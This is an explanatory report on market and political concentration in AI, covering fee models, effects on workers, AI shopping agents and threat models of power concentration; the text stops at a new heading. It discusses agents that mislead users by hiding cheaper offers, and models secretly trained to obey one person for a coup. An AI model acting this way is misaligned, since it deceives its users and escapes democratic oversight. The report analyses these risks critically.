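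Gahntz finds a risk of excessive concentration in all four scenarios, though in different parts of the supply chain. Suppliers of chips and computing power gain in every scenario. Even if models became cheap and interchangeable, they would still run on Nvidia's chips in a few companies' data centres. Gahntz therefore recommends some policies for all four scenarios, such as requiring products to work together and making it cheaper for customers to switch cloud providers.

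The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. According to 凤凰网, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of designing a web page from a single request, even though its output cost $4.40 per million tokens and Fable's cost $50. Hugging Face found that open-weight models cost about a tenth as much as leading closed ones for some uses. Buyers with simple needs already have something close to Generic AI.

At the frontier, the market looks more like Big AI. Some customers pay more than ten times as much per token for the best models, which they would have no reason to do if the cheaper ones were true substitutes. The widening gap on private tests suggests that these customers are getting better performance, and the large companies' planned spending on data centres suggests that they expect customers to keep paying for it.

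Open-weight models will perhaps match today's leading models in the summer of 2027, if the lag stays near six months. Customers' choices at that point will be a useful test. If most find the open-weight models good enough and stop paying for better ones, the market will have moved towards interchangeable models. If they pay a similar premium for the newest models, the leading developers can keep earning more than imitators, even those close behind.

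### What a financial crash could do

Investors may not wait that long. Tom Wheeler (2026), who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Spending peaked at $400 million a year in the early 1870s, nearly 5 per cent of the country's output, according to Fortune (2026). When the money ran out, many companies could not pay their debts, but their track was still useful to anyone who could afford to take it over. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* recounts that seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's railway mileage by the early 1900s.

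An AI developer that depends on outside investors could also disappear as a rival, even if its technology is as good as the leader's. A developer that loses money needs new funds for each generation of models. If investors refuse, it has to cut research and fall behind, or sell itself to a company with other sources of profit, such as a large cloud company. Competition authorities would find the sale hard to block if the developer would otherwise close.

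Investors used to think AI was a safer investment than the railways had been, because large technology companies were paying for much of the construction out of profits. Funding it from profits makes a general collapse less likely, but it also means the companies best able to survive a collapse already own most of the computing power.

The railway comparison has limits. Railways took about thirty years and more than one crash to consolidate, so governments had time to respond. Track between two cities also gave its owner a local advantage that a competitor could match only by building another line. AI chips, by contrast, lose value within a few years, and a bankrupt data centre operator might sell its capacity cheaply to start-ups as well as to established companies.

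Published model weights would also remain available after an AI bust. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight research could give others a foundation to build on after the original investors had lost their money. But those models would quickly become outdated unless someone could still afford to train their successors.

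## What market power in AI does to the businesses and workers that use it

If a crash left only two or three model developers in business, their customers would have fewer alternatives when prices rose. A seller has market power when it can charge more than its costs, or worsen its terms, without losing most of its customers. Worse terms might mean slower service, tighter limits on use or weaker protection of customers' data.

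Market power is the ability to raise prices profitably, and a small developer can have more of it than a large one. Suppose two developers each charge $10 for a task that costs $6 to run, and both raise the price to $11. Profit per task rises from $4 to $5, so each developer gains if it keeps more than 80 per cent of its sales. A large developer with close rivals may lose a third of its sales and earn less than before, while a small one may lose hardly any if hospitals have built their records systems around its model.

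A price above running costs does not prove market power, since a developer also has to pay for research. Price competition among developers protects customers for now, although the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sees structural risks to competition in the AI supply chain. Economists have begun to work out what would happen if developers stopped competing on price.

### How a single AI supplier would set its fees

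*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models AI as an input that a country imports from one foreign supplier. In one sector of the country's economy, many companies sell slightly different versions of a service, and anyone can start another company by paying a fixed licence fee. The companies employ two types of worker, and a company that adopts AI no longer needs one of those types. The displaced workers have to find jobs in the rest of the economy, where the extra competition pushes down their wages.

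The AI supplier can charge companies in two ways. A usage fee is charged on each unit of work, so it raises the cost of the service and then its price. An access fee is the same however much a company uses AI, so it doesn't change the cost of each unit. But every company needs more sales to cover it, so the market has room for fewer companies. An access fee as large as the licence fee they already pay would halve their number if total spending stayed the same, leaving customers with less variety. The licence fee goes back to the country's households, while both AI fees go abroad.

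The supplier cannot charge whatever it likes, because companies can return to their old method. The highest usage fee they will accept is:

p = m × (F / (F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s

Here m is the cost of one unit by the old method, s is the part of that cost AI does not replace, F is the licence fee and φ is the access fee. The number σ measures how readily customers switch between companies. Athey and Scott Morton call the resulting limit on the two fees the adoption frontier.

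In an invented example, companies sell language lessons. Each lesson costs $4 for a course designer's time and $7.50 for a tutor's. AI can replace the tutor, and a licence for it costs $100,000 a year. Once most companies have adopted it, tutors' wages fall by a fifth, so a company that still employs tutors pays them $6 per lesson. σ is 2, which in this model means that every company charges twice its cost per lesson.

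| Access fee per year | Highest usage fee per lesson |
|---|---|
| $0 | $6 |
| $25,000 | $4 |
| $100,000 | $1 |

With an access fee of $25,000 and a usage fee of $4, a company using AI spends $8 per lesson and charges $16. If it sells 15,625 lessons, it has $125,000 left, which exactly covers the licence and access fees. A company with tutors spends $10 per lesson, charges $20 and sells 10,000 lessons, which leaves the $100,000 it needs for its licence. Both companies break even, so neither has a reason to change its method.

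The table also shows why capping only one fee may achieve little. If a regulator limits the usage fee to $4, a supplier that was charging $6 can add an access fee of $25,000. Lessons would cost less, but fewer companies would offer them. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government would have to regulate both fees.

In textbook models, a monopolist usually keeps the usage fee low and profits from the access fee, because a high usage fee discourages use. That reasoning assumes a fixed number of companies. Here a high access fee drives some of them out, so the supplier may earn the most by combining the two fees.

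The frontier also links the supplier's prices to the wages of the workers it displaces. If the government helped former tutors into better jobs and their wages recovered, the old method would cost $11.50 per lesson again, and the supplier could raise its usage fee from $6 to $7.50. The AI supplier could therefore gain some of the benefit of a retraining programme unless the government also controlled its fees.

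### Double harm to displaced workers

Displaced workers can lose twice, first when they lose their jobs to AI and again when the AI supplier raises its price. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". Suppose a tutor earned $600 a week before AI and now earns $480 in another job. For simplicity, there is no access fee, and the cost of living is the price of a basket of one language lesson and $80 of other goods.

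| | Before AI | AI at $1 per lesson | AI at $6 per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay | $600 | $480 | $480 |
| Price of a lesson | $23 | $10 | $20 |
| Price of the basket | $103 | $90 | $100 |
| Baskets a week's pay buys | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Cheap AI leaves the former tutor somewhat worse off, because the fall in pay outweighs the saving on the lesson. The higher fee then removes most of that saving, and the tutor does not get the job back. Companies in this model use either AI or tutors, and they stay with AI until its price passes the frontier. In many other economic models, a higher price for a machine helps the workers who compete with it, because employers go back to hiring them.

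The second loss may not occur. A higher AI fee shrinks the language-lesson sector, so some course designers also move to other work. If businesses elsewhere need designers and former tutors in nearly fixed proportions, the designers' arrival creates jobs for the tutors, whose wages may rise enough to make up for higher prices. The theory does not show how common this would be, and Athey and Scott Morton did not estimate it for any real country.

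Athey and Scott Morton assume that the fees leave the country and that there is a single supplier. Almost all the fees would leave a country such as Portugal, but in the United States some would go to American shareholders and employees. The second assumption did not hold in 2026, when there was more than one supplier. A company that could use an open-weight model for a tenth of the price would compare the supplier's fee with the price of that model rather than with the wages of its former staff. Athey and Scott Morton accept that open models could limit market power in this way.

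### Tucker's reply

MIT economist Catherine Tucker wrote the published response, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025). Explaining the argument on the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025), Tucker said that the harm depends on how AI companies make their money. In Tucker's view, the gloomy forecast is based on the assumption that everyone pays for a monthly subscription whose price one company can keep raising.

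Tucker recalled a similar fear from the late 1990s. Web browsers then had a menu of "channels", and people worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a good position on it. Those charges would have added a fixed cost to publishing online, leaving fewer publishers. Instead, the menus disappeared and advertising paid for much of the internet. Very few Facebook users in Europe have chosen to pay for a version without advertisements, which suggests to Tucker that most people do not mind them much.

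Athey and Scott Morton are mainly concerned with AI that businesses buy as an input. Advertising would change who pays for a chat assistant, but a business such as a law firm is unlikely to accept advertisements in the contracts it produces. Tucker treats sales to businesses as a separate case, in which the outcome depends on how much competition there is among both AI sellers and their customers. Tucker's view of that case is close to Athey and Scott Morton's, but Tucker was more optimistic about competition among sellers, having seen little evidence of strong network effects and many mistaken predictions about how hard it would be to enter the market.

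### Concentration among the companies that use AI

Concentration among AI sellers is different from concentration among AI users, although one can affect the other. For example, a single developer could sell to thousands of small accountancy firms, or dozens of developers could sell to three airlines.

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models the industries that use AI. In the model, every company has to pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, for example to retrain staff and reorganise work. Large companies can spread that cost over more sales, so they adopt first, produce more cheaply and take customers from small ones. As AI gets cheaper, or the cost of adopting it falls, smaller companies adopt it too and win some of those customers back.

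If two companies in an industry each have 25 per cent of sales and five others each have 10 per cent, the industry's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, is 1,750. If the two large companies adopt AI and grow to 35 per cent each, leaving 6 per cent for each small one, the HHI rises to 2,630. If the small companies then adopt AI and all seven companies return to their old shares, the HHI falls back to 1,750.

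In the calibrated model, concentration peaks when about 15 per cent of companies use AI. A US Census Bureau survey put actual adoption at about 18 per cent between November 2025 and January 2026, so Firooz and colleagues expect further adoption to reduce concentration.

They calibrated the model by choosing five of its parameters so that its results came close to five facts about the American economy:

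| | United States | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AI jobs as a share of all job adverts | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Growth in AI jobs relative to the fall in AI prices | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| Companies using AI | 18% | 15.2% |
| Share of employees who work for those companies | 32% | 33.8% |
| Pay of skilled workers relative to others | 1.65 | 1.61 |

The match is fairly close, but the forecast depends on one number, the adoption rate. The model puts it at 15.2 per cent, almost exactly at the peak, which would mean the United States had only just reached the turning point. Newer Census figures, which Fortune reported in December 2026, put adoption at a quarter of businesses, so the country has probably passed 15 per cent. It is much less certain that the real peak is at 15 per cent. The calibration also uses the price of graphics chips as the price of AI and graduates' pay as a guide to the pay of people with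 AI skills.

Firooz and colleagues also looked at how concentration had changed in American industries, measuring AI adoption by the share of job adverts that mention AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, when that share grew by one standard deviation more in one industry than in another (a typical difference between industries), the top company's share of sales grew by about 8 percentage points more. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance. That fits the top of a hump-shaped pattern, where concentration stops rising with adoption. It does not yet show concentration falling, which would require the industries adopting AI fastest to become less concentrated.

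Lower concentration might not mean lower prices either. In both periods, markups, the amounts by which companies' prices exceed their costs, rose faster in industries with more AI hiring. In the model, cheaper AI cuts adopters' costs, and they keep part of the saving as profit. A subsidy of about 3 per cent of adopters' revenue would do the most good overall. Beyond that, the added harm from higher markups would outweigh the added gain in productivity.

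The model has many AI producers and lets new ones enter freely, so it leaves out the dominant supplier that worries Athey and Scott Morton. Such a supplier could change the forecast by charging an access fee, which would add to the fixed cost of adoption and price out small companies first. Industries might then stay on the rising side of the hump for longer, with AI used mainly by large companies.

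### AI agents that choose what people buy

A personal AI agent can carry out tasks for its user, such as finding and booking a hotel. If many people let agents choose for them, the companies providing them will have power over hotels and shops as well as over their own customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. Even an equal split of 84 per cent among the three companies gives an HHI of 2,352, well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

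Suppose someone asks an AI agent for a room in Lyon for under €150. The agent's owner also runs a booking site, which has a suitable room for €140 and earns €15 from each booking. An equally good room costs €130 on another site, which pays the agent's owner nothing. The agent could search its owner's site first, leave the cheaper room off its list, or offer one-tap payment for the first room and send the user to a long form for the second. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing. If it works, the owner earns €15 and the traveller pays €10 more than necessary. A search engine can also favour its owner's services, but it shows a page of results that the user can compare, while an agent may present a single choice or make the booking itself.

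*Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), a November report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. George Colville, who worked on the report, set out its economic argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026). He argues that companies with dominant agents could charge merchants excessive commissions, recommend whichever merchants paid most, and use what they know about a person to set the highest price that person would accept. He thinks commercial pressure will "almost certainly" push companies towards this conduct if users cannot easily leave.

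Most of Colville's evidence concerns opportunity. A chart lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products, from operating systems to email, and sorts them by whether they promote the company's assistant or share data with it. These links give Google and Microsoft an advantage over a start-up that has only an agent to sell. They may also make the companies' own agents better, because an agent that can already read a user's calendar needs less setup. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that such integration may improve quality and reduce transaction costs, although regulators worry that it also reinforces market power.

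In one of the few experiments, the French authority put 350 questions from would-be buyers of electronics, household appliances, hotel rooms and transport to ChatGPT and Gemini between 20 and 30 May 2026, followed by 200 questions about completing the purchase. It recorded which websites each agent visited and which it cited. The two relied on almost entirely different sites, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, so a shop's sales could depend heavily on which agent its customers use. Testing for self-preferencing would require comparing the recommended offers with the best ones available and checking whether the agent's owner profited from the gap. The difference in sites alone is not evidence of it. The authority also tested the agents through their APIs, and the apps that people use may behave differently.

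The evidence from search engines is mixed. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Tucker cites a co-author's research on services that Google launched and placed above its search results. The research found that these services had little effect on competition, because few people clicked on them and Google closed most of them. This finding is less reassuring for AI agents, since a user who has delegated a choice to an agent may never see the alternatives.

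Agents had little influence over shopping in 2026. Services that complete a purchase for the user had not yet reached France when the authority published its opinion. Agents directed less than 5 per cent of online traffic, according to the authority's figures as reported by Forkast, and that share is expected to reach 20 to 25 per cent by 2030.

### Whether the right to switch is enough

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on the largest platforms. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, by Bostoen and Krämer, describes two ways competition can fail with AI agents. The owner of a phone's operating system can shut out rival agents, or a powerful agent can steer customers away from some sellers.

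The act already deals with much of the danger to rival agents. Users must be able to remove an agent that came with their phone, unless the phone needs it to work. The owner of the operating system must also give other agents the same access to the phone's functions as its own agent (interoperability). In April 2026, the European Commission published draft measures to apply this duty to Google's Android. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, called them the first important test of whether the EU would use the act to stop one company from taking over consumer AI services.

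A user who changes agents also needs to transfer past conversations, preferences and unfinished projects. The French authority recommended making such transfers effective, but BTW Media notes that its recommendations are not binding. Tech Policy Press' *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* favours continuous transfer, which would keep several services up to date at once. People could then compare agents by quality instead of by how much data each already has on them.

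These rights would help users who know that an agent is treating them badly. The traveller in Lyon doesn't know about the €130 room and so has no reason to switch. If every agent relies on commissions for its income, users who do switch may only end up with another biased agent.

Agents can charge sellers high commissions even when they compete hard for users and offer their service free. If three agents each serve a third of travellers, and few travellers use more than one, a hotel that refuses an agent's terms loses a third of its potential guests. Hotels will recover some of the commissions through higher room prices, so travellers will pay indirectly for the free service.

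Rules about an agent's conduct would address this more directly. In 2026 the Open Markets Institute called for the EU to designate dominant agents as "virtual assistants" under the Digital Markets Act, which would bring them under its rules for large platforms. The institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, by Sally Hubbard, argues that the law should either require agents to work for their users or make sure users know when an agent is working for a company. Disclosure is easier to enforce, but it would help the traveller only if the agent also showed the cheaper room.

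Businesses that build products on a competitor's model face a similar conflict of interest. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from Vanderbilt University, proposes an equal-treatment rule like the one Narechania and Sitaraman suggested. The rule is modelled on net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat websites alike. Being able to switch protects these businesses more than it protects a traveller, because they can test several models and measure the results. But that protection is limited by how well the next-best model can do the job.

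Some people may prefer to control their own agent. A user who runs an open-weight model and pays for the computing power has an agent that earns no commissions, but shops may refuse to deal with it. Amazon has sued the start-up Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser that can shop for its users, arguing that Comet puts customers' data at risk. The Open Markets Institute suggests that a neutral body should certify agents as secure, and that platforms that admit any outside agents should admit all of them on equal terms.

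## How control of AI could become political power

A rule that makes AI agents offer travellers the cheapest room works only if lawmakers are willing to pass it and a government is able to enforce it. Some writers fear that whoever controls the most capable AI could escape such rules, or end up writing them. Most versions of the argument draw on four premises:

1. A few organisations control the most capable AI systems.
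2. These systems can replace people whose cooperation rulers and owners need today, such as workers, officials and soldiers.
3. People who are no longer needed lose their means of refusal, such as going on strike or disobeying an order.
4. Elections, courts and other existing checks do not adapt in time to make up for that loss.

Someone who accepts all four premises should expect power to become concentrated. Each premise needs to be tested separately, because evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. For example, the small number of frontier developers is not evidence that AI can replace soldiers.

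### Five versions of the argument

The economist Luigi Zingales made a version of this argument that does not depend on AI. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), he described companies that use money to gain political influence, then use the influence to make more money. He called this the "Medici vicious circle", after the bankers who came to rule Florence. His argument relies only on the first and last premises, that a company with few competitors has profits to spend and that the political system lets it buy favourable rules.

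*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) deals with deliberate seizures of power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and enough refusals can stop them. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could do much of these people's work without ever refusing, if it obeyed only the head of a government or company. They also worry that someone could secretly train a widely used model to serve one person, or that a small group could have much stronger AI than everyone else.

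Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that control of AI could become political power without anyone planning it. They compare AI with oil. Most governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A government funded by oil has less reason to provide these things, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to neglect people in the same way.

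In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that no human may end up holding power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. As AI improves, companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that replace them with AI. Each replacement may be sensible, but eventually even presidents and chief executives may have little influence over what happens.

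The fastest route from control of AI to political power is described in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The first project to build it would decide whose instructions it follows. If AGI then quickly produced far more capable AI, the project might be able to raise its own army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up, which would make it a world government in practice. The scenario depends on very fast, sustained progress that needs little outside help. Forethought describes the note as work in progress.

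These versions have different implications for whether more developers would make power safer.

| Version | Who gains power | Does someone plan it? | Would more developers prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zingales | Companies with few competitors | Yes, through lobbying and donations | Partly, because competition weakens the motive to lobby |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | A small group in a company or government | Yes | Partly, if others have AI good enough to resist |
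| Drago and Laine | Whoever receives the income from AI | No | No, if people are still not needed |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly no human | No | No, competition could speed it up |
| Forethought | The first project to build AGI | Not necessarily | Yes, if the others stay close behind |

### How exclusive the best AI is

The first premise holds at the frontier, but developers have had exclusive control of a given capability for only months before open-weight models caught up. A six-month lead could be decisive in a coup, which may be over in days. It would not let a company rely on its advantage for decades unless the lead compounded, as it might if only the leader's research sped up.

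Publishing a model's weights lets many people run a copy of it, but far fewer can run a million copies. Replacing a tax office or an intelligence service would take many copies working at once, and a few large companies own most of the data centres that could run them. Control is even narrower inside a developer, where only some of the staff can change how a model behaves.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

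States need people to pay taxes, staff the security forces and run the legal system, according to Kulveit and colleagues. AI is a long way from replacing people as a source of tax. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By comparison, oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching government revenue for signs that this is changing.

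If all other revenue stayed the same, corporate taxes would have to more than triple to reach the Norwegian share and rise about 23-fold to reach the Saudi one. Only part of that money would come from AI, since banks and supermarkets pay corporate tax too.

A ruler could stop depending on the cooperation of a large security staff sooner, because AI would not have to replace everyone. Suppose a secret police force employs 10,000 people and would collapse if 3,000 of them refused an order. If AI did all but 200 of the jobs, the ruler could fill the remaining posts with relatives and loyalists.

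Partial automation can have the opposite effect, though. If only a few hundred technicians know how to keep the data centres running, they could stop the whole force by walking out. The second premise therefore depends less on the share of jobs that AI can do than on who does the rest and how easily a ruler could replace them.

### What happens to people who are not needed

Oil-rich countries are a natural test of the third premise, because their governments have income that does not depend on citizens' work. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut deaths of young children from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial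 Guinea the figure fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog think the difference depends on how rulers judge threats to their power. An autocrat who fears the population may spend oil money on hospitals to keep people content, while one who feels safe can keep the money. People can therefore retain some influence over a government that doesn't need their taxes, as long as they can still threaten it.

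AI could remove that influence as well. Oil states still need human guards and police, who have families and may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would not refuse, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments predict unrest and stop it early. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives an oil state some reason to educate its people for other work. Drago and Laine conclude that the intelligence curse would probably be worse than the resource curse.

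Norway, by contrast, was a democracy long before it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the revenue through elections. Similarly, pensioners in many democracies seldom work and cannot strike, yet parties compete for their votes. People can lose economic importance without losing political power while elections still decide who governs, so much of the argument depends on the fourth premise.

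### Lobbying and election spending in 2026

Zingales's loop is one way elections and legislatures can fail as a check. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2025), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested part of it by following American companies' lobbying before and after mergers over two decades. After merging, companies spent 15 to 35 per cent more on lobbying, or about $70,000 to $180,000 more a year for a typical company. The increase was particularly large when direct competitors merged. Companies that set up a lobbying office after a merger tended to keep it.

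Their explanation is that competition passes the gains from lobbying on to customers. Suppose a new law would save every AI developer $1 per task. If developers compete hard on price, each cuts its price by $1 and customers get the whole saving, so no developer has much reason to pay for lobbyists. A developer without rivals might cut its price by only 50 cents and keep the other 50. If it handled 100 million tasks a year, it would gain $50 million a year from the law.

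This reasoning applies to laws that help a whole industry, but a company can also profit from a law that hurts only its rivals, however fierce the competition. Cowgill and colleagues also measured how much companies spent, not whether they got the laws they wanted. The leading AI developers have grown mainly by attracting customers and investors, with few mergers.

Their lobbying has still grown. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter,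 more than any other large technology company.

These sums are tiny for such companies. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by March, so it spent less than 20 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue and could easily spend ten times as much.

Far more money went to elections. AI companies and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million to groups linked to the industry before the congressional elections of November 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and some to groups that do not disclose their donors.

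The two main networks wanted different laws. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favoured light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. According to The Next Web (2026), the industry argues that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and help China. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

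The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

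The November results were worse for it. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger about data centres had helped Democrats, who won control of Congress.

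A super PAC can look successful by backing likely winners. One that supports 18 candidates in safe seats and 2 in close races can lose both close races and report that 90 per cent of its candidates won. By Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent on competitive races had backed losing candidates.

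Voters were therefore a real check on the industry in 2026, at least on an issue as visible as a data centre. But election results may understate how much influence the money bought. A member of Congress in a safe seat may be grateful for a donor's help. A state legislator who saw what Leading the Future spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody will be able to count how many bills were deterred this way.

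### Decisions without a right of appeal

A company can also gain power over people without influencing any law, because its contracts and technical choices set conditions for people who cannot easily negotiate them. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this private governance. The danger to people's rights is greatest when the service matters to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them.

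A welfare office that uses a closed model to screen claims could meet all four conditions. Claimants need the money, the office has built its records around one developer's system, and its staff cannot explain why the model rejected someone. If appeals go back to the same model, claimants have no real remedy. This can happen without anyone dissolving a parliament or buying an election.

European law covers only part of this problem. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but it does not give people a direct claim against every private business. Data protection law and the EU's AI Act regulate some private conduct, and the AI Act requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess how those systems affect fundamental rights. Marciniak also warns that universities without enough computing power cannot test developers' claims,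 which leaves courts and legislators with fewer independent experts.

Armies can come to depend on a developer as well. The American military used Maven, Palantir's targeting system, in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, and Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school. A government that relies on such a model has to worry that its developer may change the terms or withdraw it, and the developer may not know how the government is using it.

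### The dispute of November 2026

People may also hand over decisions to AI willingly. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. That month, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

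Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

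None of the three executives publicly proposed letting AI govern, so the practical disagreement is about where doing tasks for a government ends and governing begins. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this boundary will last. A ministry might first ask AI to summarise housing applications, then to rank them, then to decide the simple ones. Each step is a task and saves money. After a few years the ministry may have no staff who could decide the applications themselves, leaving the minister responsible for a policy that nobody there fully understands.

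Public statements are also weak evidence of what companies will do. All three executives' companies sell AI that customers value more when it can work without supervision.

### Force, rivalry and wide access

Forethought argues that a private company is the least likely kind of organisation to become a world government, because it has no police or army, while its own government has both and can monitor it and take control of it by force. The US government showed that it can override a developer in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

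Such intervention works only if officials notice in time and still have a way to act. Officials who learn about a company's abilities mainly from the company may notice late, and a government that runs its intelligence service on the company's model may find it hard to act. A successful intervention prevents rule by a company, but it may leave power just as concentrated, because control of the AI passes from a chief executive to a president or prime minister.

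Rival developers can also restrain each other. If a company used its models to interfere in politics, its competitors would have a reason to expose it and could use their own models to help find the evidence. In 2026, Anthropic and the president of OpenAI also supported opposite sides in election campaigns. Such rivalry is a good defence against one company dominating a legislature.

Rival companies do less to limit each other's political power when they all want the same thing, such as cheap electricity for data centres or low taxes on AI profits. Competition also pushes companies to replace workers, because a company that keeps its staff out of loyalty may lose customers to one that automates. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure between countries, because a state that insists on human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that does not.

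Wide access to AI could give citizens new ways to resist their government. Someone with a capable AI agent can check a thousand-page bill, prepare an appeal against a tax decision or search public accounts for signs of fraud, all of which used to require a lawyer or an accountant. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the government cannot end that help by pressuring one developer. Drago and Laine want to go further, with AI that makes people more productive now and is later under each user's direct control.

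When citizens get better AI, the government does too, and can run far more of it. A citizen may learn within minutes that a decision was unlawful and still be unable to reverse it if the courts are weak. Wide access therefore helps most where people already have institutions that respond to evidence. It does little to restore the leverage people had because they were needed, unless people with AI can do something that AI cannot do alone.

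Another objection applies mainly to the slow versions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. People might interrupt it. The votes against data centres in 2026 were an attempt to do so, and a slow decline gives voters more chances to react than a coup does. But if one town rejects a data centre, the developer may just build it in another, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a country would slow down alone while its rivals continued. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

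### Companies, governments or both

Companies control the models, but governments control the police and the army, so either would find it hard to dominate a country without the other's help. If a developer defied its government, the police could seize its data centres. A president who wanted an automated security force would need a developer's staff to build and maintain it, and they might refuse or talk to journalists.

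The danger is greatest if the two merge. This could happen openly, with a government taking over a developer, or through a bargain in which the government protects a company from competitors and the company gives the government AI that obeys one person. Such a bargain would be Zingales's loop with the means of coercion added, and both sides would have a reason to keep courts and rivals from interfering.

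Forethought still prefers a government-led project to a private one if AGI might lead to a world government. A private developer would by default align its AI to the chief executive or to the company's own rules. Democratic governments also have some experience restraining rulers, which company boards lack. Forethought would have several democracies share control, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. This does not settle the wider question of whether any single government-backed project would be safer than competing developers.

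The political effect of controlling AI depends heavily on which part of the government has control. A legislature can restrain an army today by refusing to fund it, and it can hope that officers will disobey an illegal order. An AI force might cost much less to run, and it would have no officers. The legislature would need other powers to replace these checks, such as the right to inspect the AI's instructions and to order the data centres shut down without the president's consent.

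## Whether one developer or many competing developers is safer

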